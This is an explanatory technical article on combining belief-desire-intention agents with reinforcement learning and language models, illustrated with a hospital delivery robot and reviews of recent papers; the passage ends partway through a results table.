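# Combining belief-desire-intention agents with language models and reinforcement learning: what is gained and what is lost

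## BDI agents, reinforcement learners and language-model agents, and the ways to combine them

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that stores its beliefs, desires and intentions separately. Its beliefs are the statements it currently treats as true, its desires, or goals, are the states of affairs it may try to bring about, and its intentions are the goals it has committed to and the partly executed plans for reaching them. A fixed loop, called the reasoning cycle, uses these data to choose each action. Researchers have built BDI agents since the 1980s for uses including mobile robots and air-traffic management. The mental terms are names for data structures whose contents a programmer can print out.

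Engineers also build agents in two other ways. A reinforcement learner starts with no plans and learns its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward after each action. An LLM agent runs a large language model in a loop in which the model reads a description of the situation, writes the next action, and reads the result. A hybrid agent combines a BDI program with at least one learned component, and the two share the decisions. Hybrids fit both of the views of an AI agent that the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats as separate: the engineer's assistant, a tool for getting routine tasks done, and the BDI agent, which has its roots in cognitive science and logic.

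### From Bratman's planning agents to AgentSpeak

The idea comes from philosophy. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treated intentions as elements of partial plans of action, and argued that such plans influence a person's further reasoning as well as leading to acts. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, observed that deliberation takes time, and that the longer an agent deliberates, the greater the chance that the world changes and undermines the deliberation. Having a plan reduces the deliberation needed. Someone who has decided to read a certain book today only has to decide whether to borrow or buy it, and can ignore any option that would prevent the reading.

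Plans work best when they are incomplete. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not necessarily with a plan to buy the book, since one could use a credit card. In the architecture that Bratman and his co-authors sketched, one component proposes ways to fill in existing plans and another proposes options in response to changes in the surroundings. A filter then drops options that conflict with what the agent already intends, and deliberation weighs the rest. An override lets certain conflicting options through, so that the agent can reconsider its plans when something serious enough happens. The designer has to tune the override, because plans save no effort if it triggers at every surprise, but the agent will keep to its plans when it should reconsider them if the override hardly ever triggers. The same paper distinguishes the plan library,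 which holds the recipes available to the agent, from the plans the agent has adopted.

The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) put much of this into a working program. *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes PRS as having a database of beliefs, a set of goals, a library of procedures, and a stack of procedures under way, which serves as its intentions. Each procedure specifies when it can be used and contains subgoals, so the system can start a task before deciding how to do the later parts. Georgeff and Lansky ran PRS on Flakey, a mobile robot at the research institute SRI, in an imaginary space station. Flakey planned a route, left its room, followed the hallways, and stopped whenever something completely blocked its path. When someone at a keyboard simulated a fault in one of the station's jets, the robot interrupted its task and began a diagnosis that followed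 real procedures for NASA's space shuttle. This was a demonstration, and the paper does not report the number of trials or failures.

Rao and Georgeff (1995) later argued in *BDI Agents*, on engineering grounds, that a system in this kind of setting needs all three attitudes. Their example was software that sequences aircraft for landing. It receives wind readings from only some aircraft at some moments, so it must store information about the wind between readings, and this stored information makes up its beliefs. People might ask it to land one flight at 19:00, land another at 19:01 and keep the runway as busy as possible. It may be unable to do all of this, so it also needs a record of objectives that are allowed to conflict.

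Rao and Georgeff have the system store its current choice as an intention and reconsider it only after significant changes, which avoids the problems of two alternatives. Classical decision theory would have the system recompute its best choice whenever the situation changes, but the situation may change again during the computation. An ordinary program runs its chosen procedure to the end, even if the procedure no longer makes sense. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that their argument assumes the system can instantly detect when a potentially significant change has occurred. Their air-traffic system, OASIS, was being tested at Sydney airport when they wrote.

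In 1996 Rao reduced PRS to a small logic-based language, AgentSpeak(L), usually shortened to AgentSpeak. An AgentSpeak program consists only of initial beliefs and a plan library. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) defines precisely what an interpreter does with such a program at every step. Jason, the best-known implementation, runs on Java.

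### A hospital robot as a BDI agent

Suppose a hospital robot must carry a blood sample from a ward to the laboratory, and that the main corridor may be blocked. Its belief base might read:

```
at(ward3).
holding(sample17).
battery(40).
working(service_lift).
```

The robot has two desires: that sample 17 reach the laboratory within half an hour, and that the robot itself be on its charger before the battery drops below 30 per cent. The charger is in the basement and the laboratory on the fourth floor, so tonight the two conflict. The robot has one intention, to deliver the sample by the main corridor, and has not yet carried out any of its steps. The plan library contains two plan rules for deliveries:

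```
+!delivered(S) : holding(S) & not blocked(main_corridor)
   <- go(main_corridor); go(laboratory); hand_over(S).

+!delivered(S) : holding(S) & blocked(main_corridor)
                 & working(service_lift)
   <- go(service_lift); go(laboratory); hand_over(S).
```

A plan rule has three parts, which *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) describes as a goal, its guards and its actions. In the corridor rule, `+!delivered(S)` is the triggering event. The exclamation mark marks a goal to achieve, the plus sign means that the goal has just arrived, and the capital `S` is a variable that can stand for any sample. The context condition, between the colon and the arrow, is the test that the belief base must pass before the interpreter may use the rule. The steps follow the arrow.

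A step can perform a physical action, look something up in the belief base, set a subgoal, or add or remove a belief. Vieira and colleagues give the example of an agent that books concert tickets. It looks up the venue's telephone number in its belief base, makes the call, and then pursues the subgoal of choosing the seats, for which it has a separate rule.

The `not` in the corridor rule checks only that a belief is absent. In most such languages, an agent counts a statement as false when it cannot find it among its beliefs or derive it from them (de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, 2020, *BDI Agent Architectures*). The robot therefore treats the corridor as clear until something puts `blocked(main_corridor)` in the belief base, and a broken camera has the same effect as an empty corridor. In the version of AgentSpeak that Vieira and colleagues define, each belief can carry a tag for its source,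 so a programmer can write a context condition that requires the robot to have perceived the obstacle itself, not just heard of it from another agent.

De Silva and colleagues reduce the reasoning cycle to four operations: collect new events, update the beliefs, select plans for the events, and execute a step. Vieira and colleagues divide it more finely. When the ward asks for a delivery, the robot's interpreter goes through these steps:

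1. It processes the incoming message, and a new-goal event for `delivered(sample17)` joins the events that are waiting.
2. It selects one event. If the camera has reported something at the same moment, a selection function supplied by the programmer decides which event comes first.
3. It retrieves the relevant plan rules, meaning those whose triggering event matches. Both delivery rules do, with S now standing for sample 17.
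4. It tests the context conditions of the relevant rules against the belief base. With no belief about an obstacle, only the corridor rule is applicable.
5. It selects one applicable rule, by a second programmer-supplied function if several remain.
6. It adds the rule to the intentions. A goal from outside starts a new intention, while a subgoal goes on top of the intention that produced it, so that each intention is a stack of partly executed plans.
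7. It selects an intention to advance, using a third function.
8. It executes one step of that intention, here `go(main_corridor)`.
9. It clears away anything that has finished, and the cycle begins again.

Since the interpreter takes only one step per cycle, new information can reach the belief base between any two steps. But the interpreter tests a rule's context condition only when it picks that rule. If a trolley blocks the corridor a minute later, the robot is already committed to that route and the movement fails. The failure produces a new event, for which a programmer can write another rule. There is a separate literature on how long an agent should persist with a goal in such cases.

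AgentSpeak has no equivalent of Bratman's filter either. If the low battery triggers a docking goal, the interpreter adds it as a second intention alongside the delivery, and only the programmer's function in step 7 determines which one proceeds.

If the lift breaks down as well, both rules are relevant but neither is applicable. In the formal semantics, the interpreter then discards the event, whereas practical systems start a failure procedure. Neither searches for a third route, such as one across the courtyard, even if the belief base contains a map of the whole building. A BDI agent can therefore do only what somebody has written a plan for. PRS and its descendants use ready-made plans by design, because constructing a plan from first principles can take too long for a machine that has to act in real time.

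### The same errand by reinforcement learning

The designer of a reinforcement learner describes the task with a set of states, a set of actions and a reward, and doesn't need to write plan rules. For the hospital robot, a state could consist of its location, whether it is carrying a sample, whether it has seen an obstacle in the corridor, and roughly how full the battery is. The actions are moving to neighbouring places, handing over the sample and docking. The reward might be +20 for handing over the sample at the laboratory, −1 for every move, and −5 for driving up to an obstacle that blocks the way. The robot learns a policy, which is a mapping from states to actions.

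Q-learning is one of the standard methods. It keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, an estimate of the total reward to come if the robot takes that action and then acts as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. After each action the program corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here r is the reward the robot has just received and s′ is its new state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The term in brackets is the reward plus the discounted best value available from the new state, minus the robot's previous estimate.

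Suppose α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and the robot is on the ward with the corridor blocked and both estimates at zero. It tries the lift, receives a reward of −1 and reaches the lift lobby, where the best value learned on earlier trips is 10. The estimate for the lift rises to 0.5 × (−1 + 9) = 4. On another occasion it tries the corridor, receives a reward of −5 and is still on the ward, where the best value is now 4. The estimate for the corridor becomes 0.5 × (−5 + 3.6) = −0.7. From then on, a policy that takes the action with the highest value sends the robot to the lift. The robot has learned from experience the detour that a BDI programmer had to write down, but it had to run into the obstacle to learn it. This is one reason engineers often train in simulation.

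The reward combines the two desires on one scale. If docking earns +15 and delivery +20, those figures determine how the robot trades charge against speed, and neither goal is recorded separately where someone could inspect or change it. If the hospital decides that some samples are urgent, someone has to change the reward, and usually the states too, and train the robot again. The table also contains no reasons for the robot's choices. It is at least small enough to read, but for a real building engineers replace it with a neural network, and the policy is then stored in the network's weights. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) says that such black-box models leave "almost no room for model verification and patching".

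### The same errand by an LLM agent

An LLM agent needs no plan rules and no training on the errand. An ordinary program gives the language model a text containing the task, a list of tools it may call (here move, consult the map, hand over, dock), and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes its reasoning and then a tool call. The program executes the call, adds the result to the record as an observation, and runs the model again on the longer text. ReAct, a widely used pattern from 2023, has this form. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it as interleaving reasoning and acting in language models.

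The robot's model might first write that the main corridor is the shortest way and call the movement tool, which reports that a bed is blocking the corridor. The model then writes that the service lift is an alternative and calls the tool again, which reports that the lift is out of order. At this point the BDI program above has no applicable rule left, but the language model can consult the map and propose the courtyard, because its training has covered many buildings and detours.

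In this design, the delivery goal exists as a sentence near the top of a growing text and in the model's internal representation of that sentence. Agiollo and Omicini find that some of the agents they survey keep goals and intentions in plain language, while others keep them only in the model's internal numerical representation. No interpreter stores the goal separately or checks tool calls against it. If the robot docks with the sample still on board, the text may contain an explanation, but the agent had no stored intention that could have prevented the mistake. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* lists guardrails, human approval, sessions, memory and tracing among the features that OpenAI's and Google's commercial toolkits add around the loop, but it does not list a store of goals and commitments that a fixed program must act on.

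### Six jobs for a learned component

The three kinds of agent have different weaknesses, which is why people combine them. The formal account of AgentSpeak already leaves room for this. Vieira and colleagues place the belief-update function outside the interpreter, let the programmer supply the three selection functions, and say almost nothing about what an action is. A learned component can take over at any of these points without changing the interpreter's cycle. The table sorts hybrids by what the learned component does.

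| Job of the learned component | Where it enters the BDI program | In the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Supply beliefs | Update of the belief base | An image classifier adds `blocked(main_corridor)` |
| Supply goals | Incoming events | A language model turns a nurse's spoken request into `!delivered(sample17)` |
| Choose among plans | Selection of an applicable rule | With two routes open, a learned estimate of success decides |
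| Act as a plan | Steps of a plan rule | A trained policy steers through a crowded corridor |
| Write plans | Plan library | A language model writes a courtyard rule when corridor and lift both fail |
| Talk to people | Messages in and out | A language model tells the ward why the sample is late |

Agiollo and Omicini's survey has examples of most of these. Wei and Hindriks gave a robot a trained classifier for recognising objects and left its decisions to a program in GOAL, another agent language. Montagna and colleagues used a decision tree to add a suggested action to a Jason agent's belief base. The agent's own rules then either follow the suggestion or fall back on what experts have encoded. To choose among plans, Singh and colleagues trained decision trees on past runs to estimate how likely a plan is to succeed, and Wan and colleagues used Q-learning. A plan whose steps are chosen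 by a trained policy is called a soft plan. Frering and colleagues used a language model to extract goals from a person's text, then found the plan by purely symbolic means. Many systems use language models to write plans, but Agiollo and Omicini find only a few that write them in a strict symbolic format that an interpreter could execute, including those of Schulz and Jander and of Ciatto and colleagues.

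The jobs differ in how much of the decision they hand over to the learned component. A classifier that misses the bed in the corridor causes one bad choice of route, and the designer can still read the rule that made the choice. A trained policy inside a plan rule controls everything from the rule's start to its end, but the context condition still governs when the rule may start. If the designer allows it, a rule written by a language model stays in the library and can fire on later errands that nobody had in mind when the model wrote it.

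In all six cases, a BDI program runs and uses a model for some of its work. *astra-langchain4j* (2026) is a simple example. It adds language-model calls to ASTRA, an existing agent toolkit in the AgentSpeak tradition, without changing how the toolkit works. The paper contrasts this with ChatBDI, where a language model is the interface between people and BDI agents, and with another project that builds the reasoning cycle on a language model.

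Other systems borrow only the vocabulary of BDI. *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026) simulates people deciding, among other things, whether to adopt a new technology, and describes each decision by the formula Act ← BDI(f, B, D, I, S, M). Here f is a language model, B, D and I are belief, desire and intention, S is the person's social circumstances, and M is memory. The belief covers things like education and what happened in the latest round, and the desire may be family recognition. The model takes all of this as input and returns an action. That may be quite adequate for simulating a society, but the formula has no plan rules, no context conditions, and no interpreter that must execute the intention once it exists. An AgentSpeak program cannot perform the action without the intention, whereas the language model will still return some action, perhaps the same one, if the intention is removed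 from the prompt.

Vieira and colleagues encountered this difficulty in messages between agents long before language models. They argued that a standard that defines a message by what the sender believes is useless when the sender can be any piece of software, because nothing determines what such software believes. AgentSpeak avoids the problem because its semantics defines what counts as a belief or an intention, which a paragraph headed "Intention" in a prompt does not do.

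### A map of the research, and how to read it

Agiollo and Omicini give the most detailed survey of the field. They searched five bibliographic databases and the references in earlier surveys, and found 98 papers that build machine learning into agents. They sorted these papers by the part of the BDI agent where the learning takes place. Of the 98, 50 use large language models and 68 appeared after 2020.

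The surveyed papers concentrate on representing beliefs with learned components (46 papers) and planning with them (62). Some do both, so the two groups together contain 81 papers. Only seven deal with belief revision, which restores consistency when new information contradicts old, and most of those seven turn sensor output into beliefs without resolving any conflict. Three concern the filtering of intentions. None addresses option generation, the step at which an agent works out which goals it might now take up. The survey gives inconsistent counts of papers on representing desires, with six in its text and fifteen in its table. Agiollo and Omicini attribute the gaps to reliability, since the neglected steps need output that can be checked and trained models are hard to check.

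The count of zero for option generation shows only that no paper in the sample isolates this step and gives it to a learned component. As the survey acknowledges, many LLM agents come up with possible goals while writing text, without a separate step that someone classifying the papers could identify.

A larger reservation is that Agiollo and Omicini deliberately included among the 98 some agents whose creators never called them BDI, provided that the design could be mapped at least partly onto the BDI scheme. A text describing the agent's surroundings then counts as a belief base. On these terms they include ReAct, under both belief update and planning, and Voyager, an LLM agent that stores skills in a textual memory, which they treat as a plan library. The figure of 50 therefore measures how many language-model systems can be described in BDI terms, and is little guide to how many BDI programs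 call a language model. *astra-langchain4j*, drawing on another recent survey, reports little work so far on integrating language models into agent toolkits like ASTRA, and mentions one proposed extension, to the JadexV platform, that nobody had yet implemented. The two surveys are compatible because they count different things.

Thirty-eight of the 98 papers come with public code, and 31 of those describe language-model agents, many of which have no BDI interpreter. Only 25 systems can update their models while the agent runs; the other 73 use models whose training ended before deployment. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review of how older agent designs live on in language agents, classifies the combination of BDI and language models as a research prototype.

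## Beliefs: who writes them and how they decide which plan applies

In a BDI agent, a belief is a stored statement that the choice of plan depends on. The hospital robot takes the lift because `blocked(main_corridor)` is in its belief base. If a technician deletes that line, the robot takes the corridor, even if it is still blocked. Programmers, sensors, other agents and the agent's own plan rules can all write beliefs, and in a hybrid agent so can a learned component.

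### Percepts, probabilities and model weights

A percept is what a sensor delivers, such as a camera frame or an incoming message. It goes into a function that maintains the belief base, and Agiollo and Omicini say this function also takes the existing beliefs as input. The function may ignore a percept, and a belief outlasts the percept that caused it. If the robot's camera shows a blocked corridor and the robot then turns to face a wall, it still has the belief that the corridor is blocked.

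A probability is a degree of confidence, whereas a context condition is either true or false. Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* that early BDI systems stored only single facts about the current state of the world, with no "either-or" or "if-then" statements. Such a belief base cannot store an image classifier's output of 0.7 for "blocked", so someone has to decide how to convert that number into a belief it can hold.

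The information in a language model's weights is different again. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) trained a small network on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. One believes a set of statements A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes both sets, even where they contradict each other. The training data was 10,000 documents of ten statements each, none labelled with its type of author. Of the documents the network then generated, 31 per cent were consistent with an A author, 33 per cent with a B author, and 36 per cent only with an author who believes everything. Andreas could identify the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token of a document with 98 per cent accuracy. Starting the network from the average state for A documents made it produce A statements 89 per cent of the time.

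The network had therefore learned what each type of author believes, but had no single consistent set of beliefs about the toy world. Andreas concludes that the beliefs in such a model are those of whichever author it is simulating in a given context. The argument concerns models trained only to predict text, and developers now train their assistants further to give them a steadier character. Even so, their weights contain no line like `blocked(main_corridor)` that a technician could delete to change the route.

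### Two belief stores in one agent

When a BDI program calls a language model, the agent as a whole acts on both the assumptions listed in its belief base and the unlisted assumptions the model learned in training.

*Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that prompts a language model for new plan rules while the agent runs. The system deliberately relies on the model's common sense and on the everyday meaning of the names in the program. To an AgentSpeak interpreter, `free(north)` has no meaning beyond its spelling, so the program would run the same way if the programmer had written `p7(north)` throughout. A language model will interpret `free(north)` as meaning that nothing blocks the way north, which is a helpful guess as long as the programmer used the word in its ordinary sense.

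Ciatto and colleagues do not let generated rules use actions the agent does not have, but they allow the rules to mention beliefs and goals that are new to it. In their example, an agent on a grid has to get home but cannot see it. The generated rule for exploring needs a random free direction, which the agent has no way to pick, so the system calls the model again for a rule that picks one. This gap is easy to find because the agent has a goal but no plan for it.

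An invented belief in a context condition is harder to notice. Suppose the model writes a courtyard rule for the hospital robot with the condition `unlocked(courtyard_door)`, but no sensor or rule adds a belief about whether the door is locked. The interpreter treats absent statements as false, so the rule never runs. If the model writes `not locked(courtyard_door)` instead, the condition always holds, and the robot sets off for a door that may well be locked. A programmer can catch both mistakes by rejecting any rule whose conditions use undeclared beliefs, but this removes some of the freedom that Ciatto and colleagues wanted to keep. The check cannot catch an assumption that the rule never mentions, such as that the courtyard has no steps.

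### Updating beliefs and resolving contradictions

Belief update changes the belief base when the world changes. When a porter moves the bed, the camera reports a clear corridor and the program deletes `blocked(main_corridor)`. Belief revision deals with statements that cannot all be true. Suppose the camera reports a clear corridor, but in the same minute a nurse sends a message that a bed is across it. One of the reports is wrong, and the agent has to decide which to give up, along with any conclusions it drew from that report.

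A plain AgentSpeak program can hold `clear(main_corridor)` and `blocked(main_corridor)` together, because the language doesn't define the two words as opposites. Rules for both situations then apply, and the selection function picks between them arbitrarily. Zuppiroli and colleagues describe an earlier extension of AgentSpeak, by Moreira and colleagues, that adds formal definitions of concepts so that the interpreter can check whether a new belief is consistent with them. Zuppiroli and colleagues contribute a vocabulary for recording where a belief came from, what justifies it, and when it began and ceased to hold. A program could use these records to determine that the camera's report is forty seconds newer than the nurse's, but someone would still have to write the policy for whether to prefer newer reports, cameras, or nurses.

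Learned components have mostly been used to update beliefs, even in the seven systems that Agiollo and Omicini classify as belief revision. One of these, by Jiang and colleagues, starts with the skills that other agents advertise and adjusts its beliefs about them as it finds out what they can actually do. The difficulty of checking a trained model's output is one reason for this pattern, and a shortage of training examples is probably another. A person can label thousands of photographs as "blocked" or "clear", but the right way to repair a belief base depends on everything else in it. Agiollo and Omicini suggest using a trained network to quickly flag pairs of beliefs that look incompatible and a symbolic procedure to check the result. This would save time in a large belief base, but any conflict that the network missed would remain.

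LLM agents mostly update their beliefs by adding text. If a ReAct-style agent observes that a corridor is clear and later that a bed is blocking it, both observations stay in the record, and the model has to work out again at each step which one still holds.

### A confidence level in front of the belief base

The simplest way to bring an uncertain classifier into a BDI program is to pass on its confidence along with its answer and use plan rules to decide what to do with both. *An ML-BDI Reasoner to Support Crime Investigation in Digital Forensics* (Deconto, Teixeira and colleagues, 2026) does this to help investigators work out from a building's sensor data whether anyone was in a room and, if so, how many people. The sensors can fail, and someone may switch them off to hide something.

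Their classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. For each time-stamped set of readings it returns an occupancy estimate and a confidence score, and a Jason agent receives these together with the state of the sensors. The agent accepts a confident estimate. When confidence is low, it falls back on rules that infer occupancy directly from the sensors, or it abstains. In AgentSpeak the policy might look like this, with an invented threshold and an invented sensor:

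```
+estimate(N, Conf) : Conf >= 0.8
   <- +occupancy(N).

+estimate(N, Conf) : Conf < 0.8 & working(door_sensor)
   <- !infer_from_sensors.

+estimate(N, Conf) : Conf < 0.8 & not working(door_sensor)
   <- +occupancy(unknown).
```

Here the triggering event is a new belief, so no exclamation mark follows the first plus sign. The forest's estimate becomes a belief about the forest, and only the first rule turns it into a belief about the room. An investigator can read the policy and dispute the 0.8.

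Deconto and colleagues trained the forest on 80 per cent of one dataset. They then damaged the remaining 20 per cent by erasing readings at random and simulating extended sensor outages. Across ten runs with different random seeds, the agent intervened 2,156 times and was right 1,636 times (76 per cent).

This figure would be more informative alongside the forest's accuracy on the same cases, which the paper does not give. The agent's correct answers outnumber the forest's errors in every run, but an agent can also be "correct" where the forest was already right. The column for the difference between these two counts does not match the subtraction. For the first run, 199 correct answers minus 133 forest errors is 66, but the table gives 101. The column may instead count the cases where the agent was right and the forest wrong, which would be more useful. In every run the agent's right and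 wrong answers add up to the number of interventions, so the results do not show how often it abstained. The paper also does not state the confidence level. The design is easy to follow, but the preliminary results in this two-page paper do not yet measure its benefit.

A threshold also works only if the confidence score is reliable. Agiollo and Omicini warn that neural networks can be overconfident, and a classifier that is confidently wrong about damaged data will pass any threshold the programmer sets. They propose expressing beliefs in richer logics, such as probabilistic logics or logics that tolerate contradictions without allowing every conclusion to follow from them.

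### A probability distribution outside the language model

In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) keep the whole probability distribution instead of applying a threshold to it. Their design is for LLM agents that act on a growing text record of past events. Two records can support exactly the same conclusion about the world but lead the model to different actions because they differ in wording, order or length. Chattopadhayay and Halder therefore move the belief into a separate module and hide the record from the model.

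The module needs a list of possible states of the world, s. It also needs T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a changes state s into s′, and Z(o | s′, a), the probability of observation o if the new state is s′. The belief b gives every state a probability. After each action and observation, the module updates it in two steps:

$$\bar b(s') = \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s), \qquad b'(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid s',a)\,\bar b(s')}{\sum_{s''} Z(o \mid s'',a)\,\bar b(s'')}$$

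The belief update first predicts how the action has changed the state. It then raises the probability of states in which the observation was likely and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The language model receives a fixed description of the task and a list of states with their updated probabilities, then chooses an action. It starts afresh each time it chooses an action.

Their first test is the Tiger problem, a standard exercise in planning under uncertainty. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the other door gains 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85 per cent of the time. If the odds start even, one growl on the left raises the probability of "left" to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door then scores an average of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points. A second growl on the same side raises the probability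 to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), about 0.97, and the average score for opening to about +6.7. The agent therefore does better to listen again after the first growl than to open a door.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, played 40 episodes under each of three conditions. When it was given only the latest observation, it opened a door on the first turn every time and succeeded in 32 episodes. Both results were the same when it had to keep a description of its beliefs in ordinary language. With the Belief-State Engine, it listened 1.45 times on average and succeeded in 38 episodes.

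Chattopadhayay and Halder take this as evidence that a belief must be probabilistic to help. The comparison is weak evidence for that claim, because the recorded belief of the ordinary-language version stayed at exactly fifty-fifty. Their scoring assigns fifty-fifty to any description from which it cannot extract numbers, so that version may never have kept a usable belief. The engine's advantage was also inconsistent. When they ran the same engine again on 25 episodes, as the baseline for another test, it succeeded in 21 (84 per cent), close to the 80 per cent of its rivals. They attribute the discrepancy to the model's answers varying between calls. They also state that the confidence interval for the engine's average return excludes zero, but the interval in their table runs from −4.41 to 8.24.

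Without the second step of the update, the belief never moved from even odds. The agent failed in 24 of 25 episodes, mostly because it kept listening until time ran out. This confirms that the model was using the numbers it received.

The other test was a simulated attack on a computer network with six machines, each either vulnerable or hardened, which makes 64 possible states. Average returns were −2.8 with the engine, −5.4 with the latest observation only and 7.9 with the ordinary-language belief, but the margins of error overlap heavily. In a sample of 24 pairs of histories that should lead to the same belief, choices varied less within pairs with the engine than with the ordinary-language belief. The machines never changed state in the simulation, so it did not test the prediction step.

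The abstract describes six comparison methods, ten variations and a repeat on an open-weights model. Chattopadhayay and Halder explain in the body of the paper that, because of cost, they ran two of the methods and three of the variations, and did not run the repeat.

The theorem does not depend on these experiments, but it does require four conditions. The belief must be updatable from its previous value alone, it must contain everything in the history that bears on the present state and the next observation, it must be a probability distribution over states, and the choice of action must depend only on the belief. Bayes' rule satisfies the first three, and hiding the raw record from the language model satisfies the fourth. The agent then follows a proper policy over beliefs, meaning that two histories that produce the same belief give the same action probabilities. This guarantee no longer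 holds if a developer adds the raw record to the prompt. The theorem also assumes that T and Z are correct, and it does not guarantee that the language model chooses good actions.

That assumption is the main obstacle to using the engine in a hospital. Someone would have to estimate how often beds appear in corridors, how long they stay, and how often the camera misses them. Each yes-or-no fact also doubles the number of states, so 30 independent facts make more than a billion, which calls for approximate methods. The engine has no plan rules because the language model picks each action. A BDI programmer could still reuse the module for a few important facts. A context condition could then require the probability of a blocked corridor to be below 0.1.

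### Learning the context condition from experience

In all of these designs, a person still decides under what conditions a plan is worth trying. Singh, Sardina, Padgham and Airiau used machine learning to make part of that decision in *Learning Context Conditions for BDI Plan Selection* (AAMAS, an agents conference, 2010). They gave each plan a decision tree, trained on the situations in which the agent had used the plan and whether it had succeeded. The tree estimates the plan's probability of success in the current situation. The hospital robot might learn this way that the corridor route usually fails during visiting hours, which nobody had written into the rule.

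The agent chooses plans at random, with better odds for those with higher estimates. This keeps it exploring, since a plan with a poor record is still tried occasionally, and its estimate can recover if the record was bad luck.

It is hard to tell which plan caused a failure, because plans contain subgoals. If the robot picks a bad route, the delivery fails, even though the delivery plan would have succeeded with another route. Singh and colleagues compared two ways of recording failures. One counts every failure against every plan involved, which gives the learner plenty of data but blames some plans unfairly. The other counts a failure against a higher-level plan only once the choices below it have settled, which is fairer but slower. In simulations with artificial plan libraries, each did better in some cases.

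They then proposed a compromise that counts every failure but gives the estimate less weight while the agent has little experience. A plan's weight starts at 0.5 and moves towards the tree's estimate as the agent tries more of the possible choices beneath that plan. With an estimate of 0.2 and a quarter of the choices explored, the weight is 0.5 + 0.25 × (0.2 − 0.5), or about 0.43, so the agent still has a fair chance of choosing the plan. Singh and colleagues considered this the simplest and most flexible of the three. A person can still read the resulting trees, but the agent has to fail at real or simulated deliveries to grow them, and they are only as good as the beliefs they branch on.

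### NatBDI: beliefs and plan rules in sentences

*BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments* (Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso, 2024) presents NatBDI, which keeps the reasoning cycle of a BDI agent but changes how it tests whether a plan applies. The beliefs and plan rules are written in English, and a language model compares them. A policy trained by reinforcement learning handles situations that no rule covers. NatBDI is an early system that combines BDI, language models and reinforcement learning, and its experiments show how much each part contributed.

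The NatBDI agent acts in ScienceWorld, a text game with tasks from primary-school science. After every action, the game describes the agent's surroundings, and NatBDI replaces all its old beliefs with the sentences of the new description, storing each sentence as a belief. Agiollo and Omicini list the system under belief revision, but overwriting avoids contradictions rather than resolving them. It works here because the game provides a full description at every turn. An agent that sees only part of its world would lose its beliefs about everything outside its view. Ichida and colleagues leave adding a memory for past observations to future work.

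Plan rules follow a fixed template with free wording inside it. One for the hospital robot might read:

```
IF your task is to deliver the sample
CONSIDERING you are on the ward
   AND the main corridor is blocked
THEN:
PLAN TO reach the service lift,
go to the laboratory,
hand over the sample
```

The parts correspond to the triggering event, context condition and steps of an AgentSpeak rule, and "PLAN TO" marks a subgoal. Someone who has never programmed an agent could write this.

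The context condition can no longer be a lookup, since the game may never use the rule's exact words. NatBDI turns to natural language inference (NLI), the task of classifying whether one sentence follows from another. An NLI model usually has three answers: the second sentence follows, it contradicts the first, or neither. NatBDI merges the last two into "does not follow". If B is the set of belief sentences and C the set of context sentences, a rule is applicable when

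$$\bigwedge_{c \in C}\ \bigvee_{b \in B}\ \mathrm{nli}(b, c)$$

is true, that is, when every context sentence follows from at least one belief.

Ichida and colleagues work through a case with two beliefs, one naming the room as the kitchen and the other reporting a cupboard with its door shut. The rule requires the agent to be in the kitchen and to see a closed cupboard. The NLI model judges all four pairs:

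| Context sentence | Kitchen belief | Cupboard belief | Follows from some belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| you are in the kitchen | true | false | true |
| you see a closed cupboard | false | true | true |

Both rows contain a "true", so the rule is applicable. If the cupboard were open, a correct model would return "false" twice in the second row and the rule would not be applicable.

Under the formula, each context sentence must follow from a single belief, so a condition that follows only from two beliefs together fails. A rule-writer also can't rely on the absence of a belief, which is enough to satisfy `not blocked(main_corridor)` in AgentSpeak. In NatBDI, "the main corridor is not blocked" fails unless some belief supports it.

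The formula also affects how errors build up. If a model wrongly accepts one belief-sentence pair in a hundred and its errors are independent, a false context sentence checked against 20 beliefs has about an 18 per cent chance of being accepted at least once. Longer context conditions make it more likely that a good plan is ruled out, because a single missed inference is enough to reject it.

When no rule is applicable or a plan fails, a policy takes over. The policy is a Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN) trained separately on each task. According to Ichida and colleagues, DRRN was the best method for ScienceWorld at the time. It proposes one action at a time for at most 50 turns, and the agent treats each action as a one-step plan.

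Ichida and colleagues tested the agent on two tasks and varied the size of the plan library. In the easy task, tested in 75 variations, the agent has to find a non-living thing and put it in a given container. In "melt", tested in nine variations, it has to find a substance, put it in a suitable vessel and heat it. The scores are averages, with a maximum of 1, and the last two columns show how much of each score came from each component.

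| Task | Plan rules | Score | Earned by plan rules | Earned by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a non-living thing | 0 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| | 8 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| | 15 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| | 23 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| | 30 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
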